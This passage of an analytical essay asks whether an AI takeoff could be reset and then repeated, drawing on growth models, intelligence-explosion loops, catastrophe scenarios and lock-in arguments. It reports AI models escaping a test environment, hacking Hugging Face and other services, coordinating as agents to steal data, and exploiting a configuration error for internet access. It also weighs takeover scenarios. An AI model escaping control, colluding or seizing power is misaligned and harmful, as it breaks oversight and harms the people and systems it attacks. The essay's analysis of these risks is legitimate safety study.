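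This hypothesis has little direct support. The scaling results compare cities of different sizes, and a single civilisation may not follow the same curve as it grows. Runaway growth also requires the exponent β to be greater than 1.

### Explosion or implosion

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats growth as partly random. His main model describes gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Roughly, the growth rate is the sum of a term that rises with output, a constant term for wear and decay, and a random shock. Shocks such as epidemics and lucky inventions can therefore move output off its expected path.

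Using estimates that go back to 10,000 BC, Roodman found that the growth rate had risen roughly as output to the power 0.55. This corresponds to an r of about 1.55 in the first equation, well above the threshold for reaching infinity. The fitted model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047 and the chance that there will never be one at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman did not take this literally, since infinite output is physically impossible. He suggested it could mean either that output may yet increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system could implode if economic activity undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources.

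Roodman simulated a version without random shocks, in which the inputs were technology, capital, population and education. With illustrative numbers, a small difference in starting levels determined whether the economy exploded. When every input except population started at 0.03117, the economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded. When those inputs started at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, the economy sank into a permanent poverty trap because its assets decayed faster than it could replace them.

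The simpler equation with only one variable also has a threshold above which an economy eventually explodes and below which it shrinks. Survivors of a catastrophe would be on course for another explosion if they were still above the threshold, but would need a run of good luck to escape if they were below it. We can learn little from history about where the threshold lies for a ruined industrial society, because its survivors would start with ruins, books and depleted mines, which the first farmers didn't have.

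### Three feedback loops in AI

Models of AI itself suggest a more specific way for one explosion to follow another. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. The loops differ in how long they take and how far they can go. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

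| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

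The chance of each explosion depends on whether doubling research effort more than doubles progress, so that each round of progress speeds up the next. For software, Forethought cites an estimate that one doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of progress, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range includes values below and above 1, the estimated chance of a software explosion is close to 50%. Forethought expects the software explosion to come first because the work is entirely digital, and the one in chip production to come last because it needs capable robots.

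Forethought's "bumpy" scenario comes closest to repeated takeoffs. In it, a rapid software explosion slows after multiplying effective compute about a thousandfold, which by Forethought's conversion is roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. AI at that stage would still rely on chips from factories that people run. Later, as AI takes over chip design and then production, a second explosion starts slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast.

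It is doubtful that this would count as two takeoffs. Forethought says that in the bumpy scenario, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. The first burst would then fall short of superintelligence, making it a false start followed by one takeoff. In Forethought's rapid scenario, the software explosion is much larger, but it shortens the delays in the other loops so much that they speed up before the software explosion noticeably slows. Two separate takeoffs without a collapse would require a software explosion large enough to produce superintelligence but too small to speed up the other loops before it slows. That is possible, but the range looks fairly narrow.

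Ord's paper, which Forethought published in August 2026, weakens the link between these estimates and a runaway explosion. Researchers can measure whether doubling the effort more than doubles the result within the range they have observed, but whether growth runs to infinity depends on the whole future course of the curve, and returns can rise or fall along the way. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he thinks researchers should also track how far the generation time can fall. The loops that make up AI research range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines. The fastest loops cover only a small part of the work and would probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also advanced.

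He therefore expects progress during an explosion to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off. Ord also shows that an explosion can be complete by one measure and still leave much room for improvement. For example, the average time an AI works before making a mistake goes to infinity when it stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, but it may still be unable to do other kinds. A later explosion could come in abilities that the first one did not improve.

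### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made the most careful recent attempt to measure the software loop. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, and concluded that at present it probably would not.

The calculation estimates how much further improvement follows from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Research effort at AI companies and the efficiency of their algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. That 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. To sustain the acceleration, those 0.065 points would have to make AI research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% per point.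 Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. A 1% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, and without more people and chips the process would gradually slow.

The gap is much smaller than the five- to tenfold shortfall Ramez Naam calculated, and it may not exist. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If that replaces the threefold figure and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They call their result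 a rough calculation and say the gain per point has recently been increasing.

Other evidence shows that researchers use AI far more than they did, but not how much it speeds up research. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but such estimates are hard to check.

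A direct test produced less impressive results. Volunteers had made a small language model 33 times faster to train through 82 successive improvements, with each 1% of speed taking roughly 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised training program and up to $10,000 to spend on improving it further, but they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare present AI agents to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit.

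If this comparison is right, the next few years may bring several short accelerations before any takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues call these growth spurts and give two reasons for them. First, some improvements soon reach a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Second, other improvements are limited by work that AI cannot yet speed up. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Reducing the computing power for that process tenfold reduces the total by a factor of 1.8, and even a thousandfold reduction doesn't quite halve the total. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process, when another spurt can begin. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar constraint called frontier hardening, in which further improvements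 become harder to find as capability advances.

### What curve fitting can show about recurrence

Historical data are a weak guide to how many explosions there have been, let alone how many there will be. Hanson sees two great accelerations in world output, separated by long periods of steady exponential growth. Roodman fits a single accelerating curve to much the same history, and on his graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions become "gentle undulations". Both models fit fairly well. Sandberg describes a starker disagreement about a list of turning points in evolution and history. Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to the list and found that the present was about halfway along it. Ray Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade.

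A curve that fits the past well can also fail soon afterwards. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Since about 1970, population has grown too slowly to match it. Hanson's industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures gross world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Growth could still accelerate again, but these failures show that the date and speed of the next acceleration are the least reliable predictions from such curves.

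A more basic problem for repeated takeoffs is that the data contain no worldwide collapse of an industrial society. A model can include a term for decay or random shocks, as Roodman's does, but the historical data cannot show how an economy behaves after losing its power stations and chip factories.

Taken literally, many of these equations make a second explosion certain. In the first equation, growth depends only on the current level of A, not on the date or earlier events. If a disaster returned capability to 1 in the numerical example, the curve would run towards infinity again in another four years, and it would do so after every later disaster too. This result depends on assuming that k and r are the same after the disaster as before, although the survivors might have poorer ores, fewer people, better books or no wish to build AI again.

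## How a takeoff could be stopped or undone

A growth equation can represent a disaster as a lower value of A, but a real disaster would have to undo superintelligence physically. Switching it off would not be enough, because superintelligence would be software, and anyone with a copy, enough working chips and a power supply could restart it. A reset would require that survivors lack at least one of these and cannot quickly replace it. A disaster before superintelligence arrives would stop a takeoff rather than undo one, so a later takeoff would be the first to finish.

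MacAskill describes four possible causes of a setback after superintelligence: an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a failed AI takeover, and a ban on advanced AI combined with a falling population. He assumes that superintelligence would not prevent them, which is open to dispute. How close each would come to a reset depends largely on how much the machines still rely on people at the time.

### The people and factories behind the machines

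AI currently relies on people at every stage, from mining and refining materials to running power stations, building chip factories and replacing failed parts. A few companies control the most specialised stages, and *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that some steps depend on a single company worldwide. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips. AI chips also need very fast memory, and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* lists only three main producers of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

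Both groups want to halt AI development, and a concentrated supply chain makes a halt look easier to enforce. But Forethought, which is not arguing for a halt, names many of the same companies and countries. China has a partial alternative in the manufacturer SMIC, which makes AI chips on older equipment, though PauseAI reports that its yields are low.

Losing the chip industry would be hard to reverse even if its buildings survived. According to Forethought, chip research often relies on specialised knowledge that individual researchers pass from master to apprentice.

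Existing chips would outlast the industry by some years. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and that problems with the chips or their memory caused 58.7% of the stoppages. If each of those problems had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips a year. At that rate, a stock of a million chips would shrink to about 350,000 after ten years, 120,000 after twenty and 5,000 after fifty.

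This is only a rough guide. The true loss among new chips is probably lower, because restarting a machine fixes many faults. But chips fail more often as they age, and a data centre also needs working pumps, fans and power supplies. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small group of survivors with a well-stocked data centre might keep an existing superintelligence going for decades, even if they could never train another.

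### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic would kill people and leave the machines intact. MacAskill thinks even the worst engineered pandemic would most likely kill vast numbers of people and cause society to collapse, but not cause extinction, because it would be very hard for any pathogen to reach everyone. Remote islanders, researchers in Antarctica, submarine crews and people with rare genetic resistance might survive.

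The data centres, the chip factories and every copy of the models would also survive at first, but most of the workforce would be dead. If 99% of people died, a chipmaker with 80,000 employees would have about 800 left, many of whom would be looking for food, and its suppliers in other countries would have similar shortages. Most power stations would stop when their fuel ran out or a fault went unrepaired, though some hydroelectric and solar plants could run much longer.

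Whether this became a reset would depend on what the survivors did over the next decade or two. If some kept a data centre running on its own power supply, they would still have a superintelligence, which could advise them on what to repair first. If nobody did, the chips and stored copies would decay until there was nothing left to restart. A much less deadly pandemic, such as one that killed a fifth of humanity, would be unlikely to cause a reset because most of the engineers would survive.

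### Nuclear war and famine

A nuclear war would destroy machines as well as people. Hunger would probably kill far more people than the explosions, because soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated the effects in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather in models of fisheries and of four crops: maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They calculated how much food each country would have once its stores ran out, assuming international food trade had stopped and each country fed as many people as it could keep alive. The table gives three of their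 six scenarios.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in calories from the four crops | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 7% on average over five years | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | About 90% after three to four years | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

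Even a 7% fall would be larger than any since global records began in 1961. A different crop model gives a similar result for the largest war. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that world maize production would drop by about 80% and take seven to twelve years to recover from a nuclear winter.

The amount of soot is the most disputed part of the calculation. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the fires from a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to cool the planet for long. Xia and colleagues also leave out most of the ways people might adapt, along with the fighting that a famine would probably cause. Their totals are best read as the outcome if the soot rises as they assume and countries do not help one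 another. Even in their worst case, roughly a billion people survive.

A reset is more likely than the death toll alone would suggest because of where the survivors would live. Xia and colleagues found that Australia and New Zealand would keep much more of their food supply than most countries, and MacAskill expects New Zealand and parts of South America to suffer less than the north. None of these places makes advanced chips. Chipmaking depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which are all in the Northern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be worst. Survivors in the south might have some data centres and copies of the models, but they could not make new chips. A reset therefore looks likely after the largest war, unless they could rebuild the supply chain before the old chips wore out. It looks much less likely after a war between India and Pakistan,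 because some of the chipmaking countries would probably keep functioning.

Advanced AI could itself make such a war larger or more likely. MacAskill points out that an AI-driven arms race might greatly expand nuclear stockpiles, in which case scenarios based on today's arsenals would be too mild. And if one country seemed about to use superintelligence to gain lasting control of the world, its nuclear-armed rivals would have a reason to attack before it did, and the attack might stop the takeoff partway.

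### A failed AI takeover

In MacAskill's third route, a powerful coalition of AI systems tries to seize control. People defeat it, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but the struggle leads to nuclear exchanges, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure or the near-destruction of the electricity grid.

Nothing on this scale has happened. The closest event came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Trager's *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents were involved, and they planned the attack on a message board they had set up, then stole private information. The incident is evidence that AI systems can coordinate against their developer's wishes,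 but very weak evidence that they could bring down a civilisation, since the targets were computer systems rather than power stations or food supplies.

A failed takeover that led to a large nuclear war would have the effects of that war. Damage to the power grid alone would be less likely to cause a reset. Large grid transformers can take years to replace, and a blackout that long would kill many people, but the chip factories and many engineers would remain, as would any AI models used to resist the takeover.

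However, the survivors of a failed takeover might reasonably decide to erase all advanced models and dismantle the chips that ran them. They might even erase the systems that had helped them, since it could be hard to tell which ones were trustworthy. Even if people could have repaired the physical damage in ten years, the loss of advanced AI would then last much longer. But the survivors would have to be very thorough, because a single hidden copy would allow someone with enough chips to start again.

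### When machines can maintain themselves

All of these judgements change once machines can run and reproduce their own supply chain. In the chip-production loop that Forethought describes, robots eventually mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. Robots don't catch diseases or need harvests, so the mines, power stations and factories could carry on even if a pandemic killed 99% of people. A nuclear war could still destroy some of them, and soot would reduce the output of solar panels, but the surviving machines could repair the damage without waiting for human society to recover.

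Killing or scattering people would then no longer reset the process. Even human extinction might not, because the machines could continue alone. That would be an existential catastrophe for people, but it would not lead to a dark age and a second takeoff.

Superintelligence is therefore most vulnerable to a human collapse between its arrival and the point when machines can do without people. This period could be fairly long, since Forethought expects chip production to be the last loop that AI takes over. If better software alone produced superintelligence, it would arrive in a world where people still did nearly all the mining, building and repair work. It might shorten the period considerably by designing better robots and faster ways to build factories.

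Even if robots did 99% of the work in the supply chain, a chip factory could still stop because it lacked one chemical that only people knew how to make. But the existing chips would keep working for some years, and a superintelligence with capable robots could use that time to find a substitute. A reset is therefore most plausible early in a takeoff, when there are few robots and people do most of the physical work.

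This casts doubt on some of the numbers in discussions of repeated takeoffs. For illustration, MacAskill supposes that after superintelligence there is a 10% chance of a setback from a pandemic and a 5% chance of one from a nuclear war. If machines could maintain themselves within five years, a pandemic would mostly have to strike in that period to cause a reset, so 10% would look high. If it took them fifty years, 10% would be easier to defend.

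### Pauses in training and proposals for a longer halt

Companies and governments can also stop AI development deliberately, without destroying anything. Several such stops happened in 2026, all of them short and partial.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller-scale training continued. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued too.

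OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). AI systems helped prepare for the restart, as OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found.

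Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic still employs these people and could move them back.

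Anthropic also plans an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might pass through six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add 12 to 18 months, which could matter a great deal for safety but would only slow a takeoff.

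In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called for slower progress that would "still seem fast", rather than for stopping a takeoff. WPXI quotes his later view that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He regards a six-week delay as a substantial concession because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right in competitive terms, but the chips, existing models and researchers are all still there afterward.

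Others want governments to go much further. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a ban on superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a treaty to establish one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a milder option: the government would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models until it has rules that would let training resume.

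Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal to build the halt into the hardware. Manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train new models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. The pause might last ten years. If training chips failed at 10% a year, only about a third of today's stock would still work by then, so this plan would leave more to rebuild than any of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. But existing models would have kept running, the factories would have stayed in business, and an engineer who was 35 at the start would be only 45 at the end. Chipmakers might need a few years to switch back to training chips, but they wouldn't have to reinvent them.

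Existing models would also help developers catch up. *AI breakout time* argues that, for this reason, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A pause that starts late in a takeoff would therefore be easier to break quickly, and progress could resume at close to full speed when it ended.

Halting training would not remove a superintelligence that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the general point that governments need to control how people run dangerous systems once developers have trained them. A government could order every copy switched off, but this would be a reset only if the copies also disappeared and nobody kept the means to make a replacement. Even a temporary international halt currently looks unlikely. Nautilus notes that the American and Chinese governments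 have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and Trager sees little hope that they will agree to a binding treaty on its pace for now.

### A ban that outlasts the industry

In MacAskill's fourth route, a halt could become a reset without any sudden disaster. Humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence but has frightening close calls. A broad movement against advanced technology then secures a complete ban on advanced AI, while birth rates stay low for centuries. Key industries close, and the universities and companies that held their knowledge decline. By 2400, in MacAskill's example, a few hundred million people live in low-technology societies that can no longer make advanced chips. Eventually the population grows again, making another takeoff possible.

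The arithmetic of the decline is plausible. If women have 1.5 children on average and a stable population requires 2.1, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. At that rate, ten billion people would become about 350 million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries.

It is harder to believe that the decline would continue for so long. Some groups have many more children than others. If their descendants also had large families, they would make up a growing share of the population, and it would eventually stop shrinking. A smaller population would not necessarily lose its technology. The United States has about 350 million people and runs a large part of the chip industry, though it relies on other countries for essential machines and materials.

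So success would depend mostly on the ban. It would have to cover every country until the last people who understood the machines had died without training successors, which might take 60 or 70 years. It would also have to cover the manufacture of advanced chips, since a society that kept making them for other purposes would keep much of what it needed to build AI again. Any country that broke the ban could gain an enormous advantage over the rest. A superintelligence might make enforcement easier, but it would have to be kept running to do so.

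## Why the first takeoff could be the last

All of MacAskill's routes to a setback begin with superintelligence arriving in a world that can still collapse, but that vulnerability may not last long. Human extinction, permanent rule by AI or a stable order directed by people could each prevent a second takeoff, because each would be impossible or nearly impossible to reverse. Settlement beyond Earth is more a form of protection, but it could have much the same effect by making a collapse everywhere at once very unlikely.

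### Extinction and rule by AI

Human extinction would rule out another takeoff by humans, though perhaps not by another species or by aliens. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers a world in which humans die out but most other mammals survive. He puts the chance that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation at more than 50%, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. These are personal judgements, and the first is hard to reconcile with the hard-steps model. If human-like intelligence was one of Carter's improbable steps, another species would probably not repeat it in the time left. Even if one did and went on to achieve a takeoff, that would differ from the case considered here, in which people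 survive and rebuild.

A successful AI takeover would also end the series in most cases, because civilisation would continue without human control. MacAskill expects that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Superintelligence would keep operating, so nobody would have to develop it again. The AI systems might later make further leaps in capability, but these would be accelerations within a continuing technological society, like the successive growth modes in Hanson's model.

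An AI takeover might not be permanent. AI systems might seize power and kill the workers who run the chip supply chain before robots could replace them. The systems could then fail as their hardware wore out, leaving any human survivors to face a reset. A system capable of seizing power would presumably foresee this problem, but it might have to act early anyway, before its developers could shut it down. Victorious AI systems might also fight one another later, or fail to align their own successors. Whether AI rule would be permanent therefore depends on much the same thing as whether a human-directed order would be, namely how long an institution run by AI systems can last.

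### The argument that an order could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an institution, if run by AI, could pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but their argument does not rely on superintelligence. The values might be a democratic constitution, a religion, a ban on certain weapons or the wishes of a small group.

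The argument begins with how to preserve values. Written rules do this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, either emulated human brains or AI systems that have studied the founders' intentions in depth. An institution could start up one of these minds whenever a hard case arose and ask it for a ruling.

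A stored mind is a string of digits, so extra copies can protect it against errors. If each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, a single unprotected bit has only about a 0.4% chance of never flipping in a billion years. If the institution instead keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five each day to whatever the majority shows, an error lasts only if at least three copies of the same bit flip on the same day. In a petabyte of data, which is eight thousand trillion bits, the chance of even one such error in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake under the data centre could damage several copies at once, so the institution would also keep copies at many sites and replace any that it lost.

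Storing values perfectly doesn't guarantee that AI systems will keep acting on them. An AI that works in the world has to learn, and what it learns might change its aims, as often happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a version it had already tested. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the AI doing it. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, brief each differently and have them discuss the answer. If some argument regularly led its systems to abandon their values, the institution could stop them from considering it. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy or even technology altogether.

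Hanson doubts that AI systems would keep their values just because they need not die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. *Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays even though it doesn't age. Programmers keep altering a system to suit new hardware and new customers, its parts become entangled, each further change takes more work, and eventually someone replaces the whole thing. Error correction can't prevent this, because it can happen even when every bit is exactly as the programmers left it. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems and empires, and asks whether a world government would also decay.

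Frequent resets partly answer Hanson, because they discard accumulated changes along with accumulated experience. But they work best in a society that has stopped changing. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about an order that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. An order that kept inventing and expanding would have to adapt to new conditions, which makes Hanson's comparison with software much harder to dismiss.

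The last part of the argument concerns enemies and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Past regimes fell to invasion, succession struggles, new technologies and revolts. Ending death would not have saved most of them. The average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, according to an analysis by Sandberg that the paper cites. But a worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and a strike or mutiny could not bring it down because AI systems would do every essential job.

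If necessary, a dominant power could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

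The risk from natural disasters is small in any one century but adds up over time. The paper cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing extinction or a permanent collapse. If that rate stayed the same, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so the institution would have to be much hardier than humanity. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be. An asteroid or a supervolcano threatens the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, much as a nuclear war would fill it with soot, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy while the sunlight was blocked.

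Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is technically feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would do it. They are confident in the points about storage and outside disruption, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

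The paper's argument also requires somebody to solve alignment, though in an easier form than usual. The AI systems need only human-level ability, and they don't have to compete with less trustworthy systems if the institution can ban those. If nobody solves even this version, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world, according to the paper. That would be far worse for people, but it would probably also rule out a second takeoff.

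### Competition and shared flaws

The assumption of dominance is more doubtful. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most causes of political change, including death, the turnover of generations and natural shocks. He considers competition between societies the cause most likely to persist, since a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

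Karnofsky also describes three ways competition might end. Whoever automated research first, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead and take control of the Earth. Fearing this, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might prove much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill adds that countries could have AI systems enforce treaties, provided each side could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. Hanson doubts that any one project would pull so far ahead.

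If a society can lock itself in, it may eventually do so. Karnofsky observes that it keeps getting new chances until it does, and may then never get out. That reasoning holds only if the society lasts, because a collapse could take away the technology that made lock-in possible.

Rivalry could make a reset more or less likely. Several powers with superintelligence could fight a war that wrecked them all, while a single government would only have rebels to fight. But rivals would keep separate factories and copies of their models. A disaster that ruined one might spare another, and the ruined one could buy or steal back what it had lost.

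A single dominant order would lose that protection. Hanson calls global governance a single point of failure in *Will World Government Rot?*, and Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty here, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a more divided one. A thousand copies of one AI are good protection against a fire at one data centre, but they all share the same weaknesses. A misleading argument that convinces one copy may convince them all, and a majority vote would then confirm the mistake.

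Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the institution has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, and it replaces a lost site by the next day. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five on the same day within a billion years is about 0.04%. Suppose instead that a flaw shared by every site destroys them all at once, on average once in a million years. The institution then has a 37% chance of lasting a million years, and building more sites doesn't improve it.

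However, Hanson and Karnofsky mostly ask whether values and governments would last, whereas a second takeoff requires losing the technology itself. Nuclear reactor technology survived the fall of the Soviet Union in 1991. An order built on AI could likewise drift in its values, split or fall to rebels many times while superintelligence kept running somewhere. Even unending military competition wouldn't necessarily bring a dark age. Karnofsky thinks it might instead fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive digital beings.

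A society can also be secure against collapse without locking in its values. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist every source of change except those their founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such a society could change its views on almost everything without collapsing, and so never need a second takeoff.

### The gap between superintelligence and security

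A common objection to repeated takeoffs is that superintelligence would make later catastrophes irrelevant. An aligned superintelligence would prevent pandemics and wars, and a misaligned one would kill or disempower people first. MacAskill replies that this overestimates how soon protection would be complete. Several governments or companies might control superintelligent systems without trusting one another. Technology that detected outbreaks sooner could also make biological weapons cheaper and military crises faster. An aligned AI that everyone trusted to overrule national governments is possible, but he thinks there could still be many opportunities for very large mistakes in the first few decades after AGI.

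If he is right, a takeoff can produce superintelligence well before it produces lasting security, and a reset can happen only between the two. A superintelligence could design protections quickly, but putting them in place may take much longer. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. It might draft a disarmament treaty that would benefit every nuclear power, but some might refuse to sign it because a rival had built the AI.

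A longer gap leaves more time for a reset. If the chance of a reset were a constant 0.2% a year, the risk would be about 1% over a five-year gap and nearly 10% over a fifty-year gap. In practice, the yearly risk would probably fall as machines came to depend less on human workers.

Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect a fairly short gap. If AI greatly speeds up technology and politics, a single year could bring decades' worth of upheaval. Even leaders who only wanted to stay alive and in power would then have to make the world more stable early on. They could do it in stages, first building an order likely to last a few decades, then using that time to make it last a few centuries.

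But faster change would also bring wars and accidents sooner, perhaps before anyone had taken the first of these steps. If one power tried to impose security, it might even provoke its rivals into war. A gap of several decades seems too long if machines soon become self-sufficient and the major powers cooperate, but it is quite plausible if either condition fails.

MacAskill sees this as a modest argument for a world in which one broadly trusted coalition holds most of the power, since fewer governments could then start a global war. He also warns that a malevolent or incompetent coalition could lock in a terrible future. Hanson gives that danger more weight, arguing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to hold back competition while humanity reflects on its values would risk creating the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

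### Settlements beyond Earth

Settlements in space would make a second takeoff less likely because a disaster on Earth would no longer reach everyone. As long as one self-sufficient settlement still had superintelligence, survivors on Earth could get it back by radio or ship, much as survivors of a regional collapse could get it from a neighbouring country.

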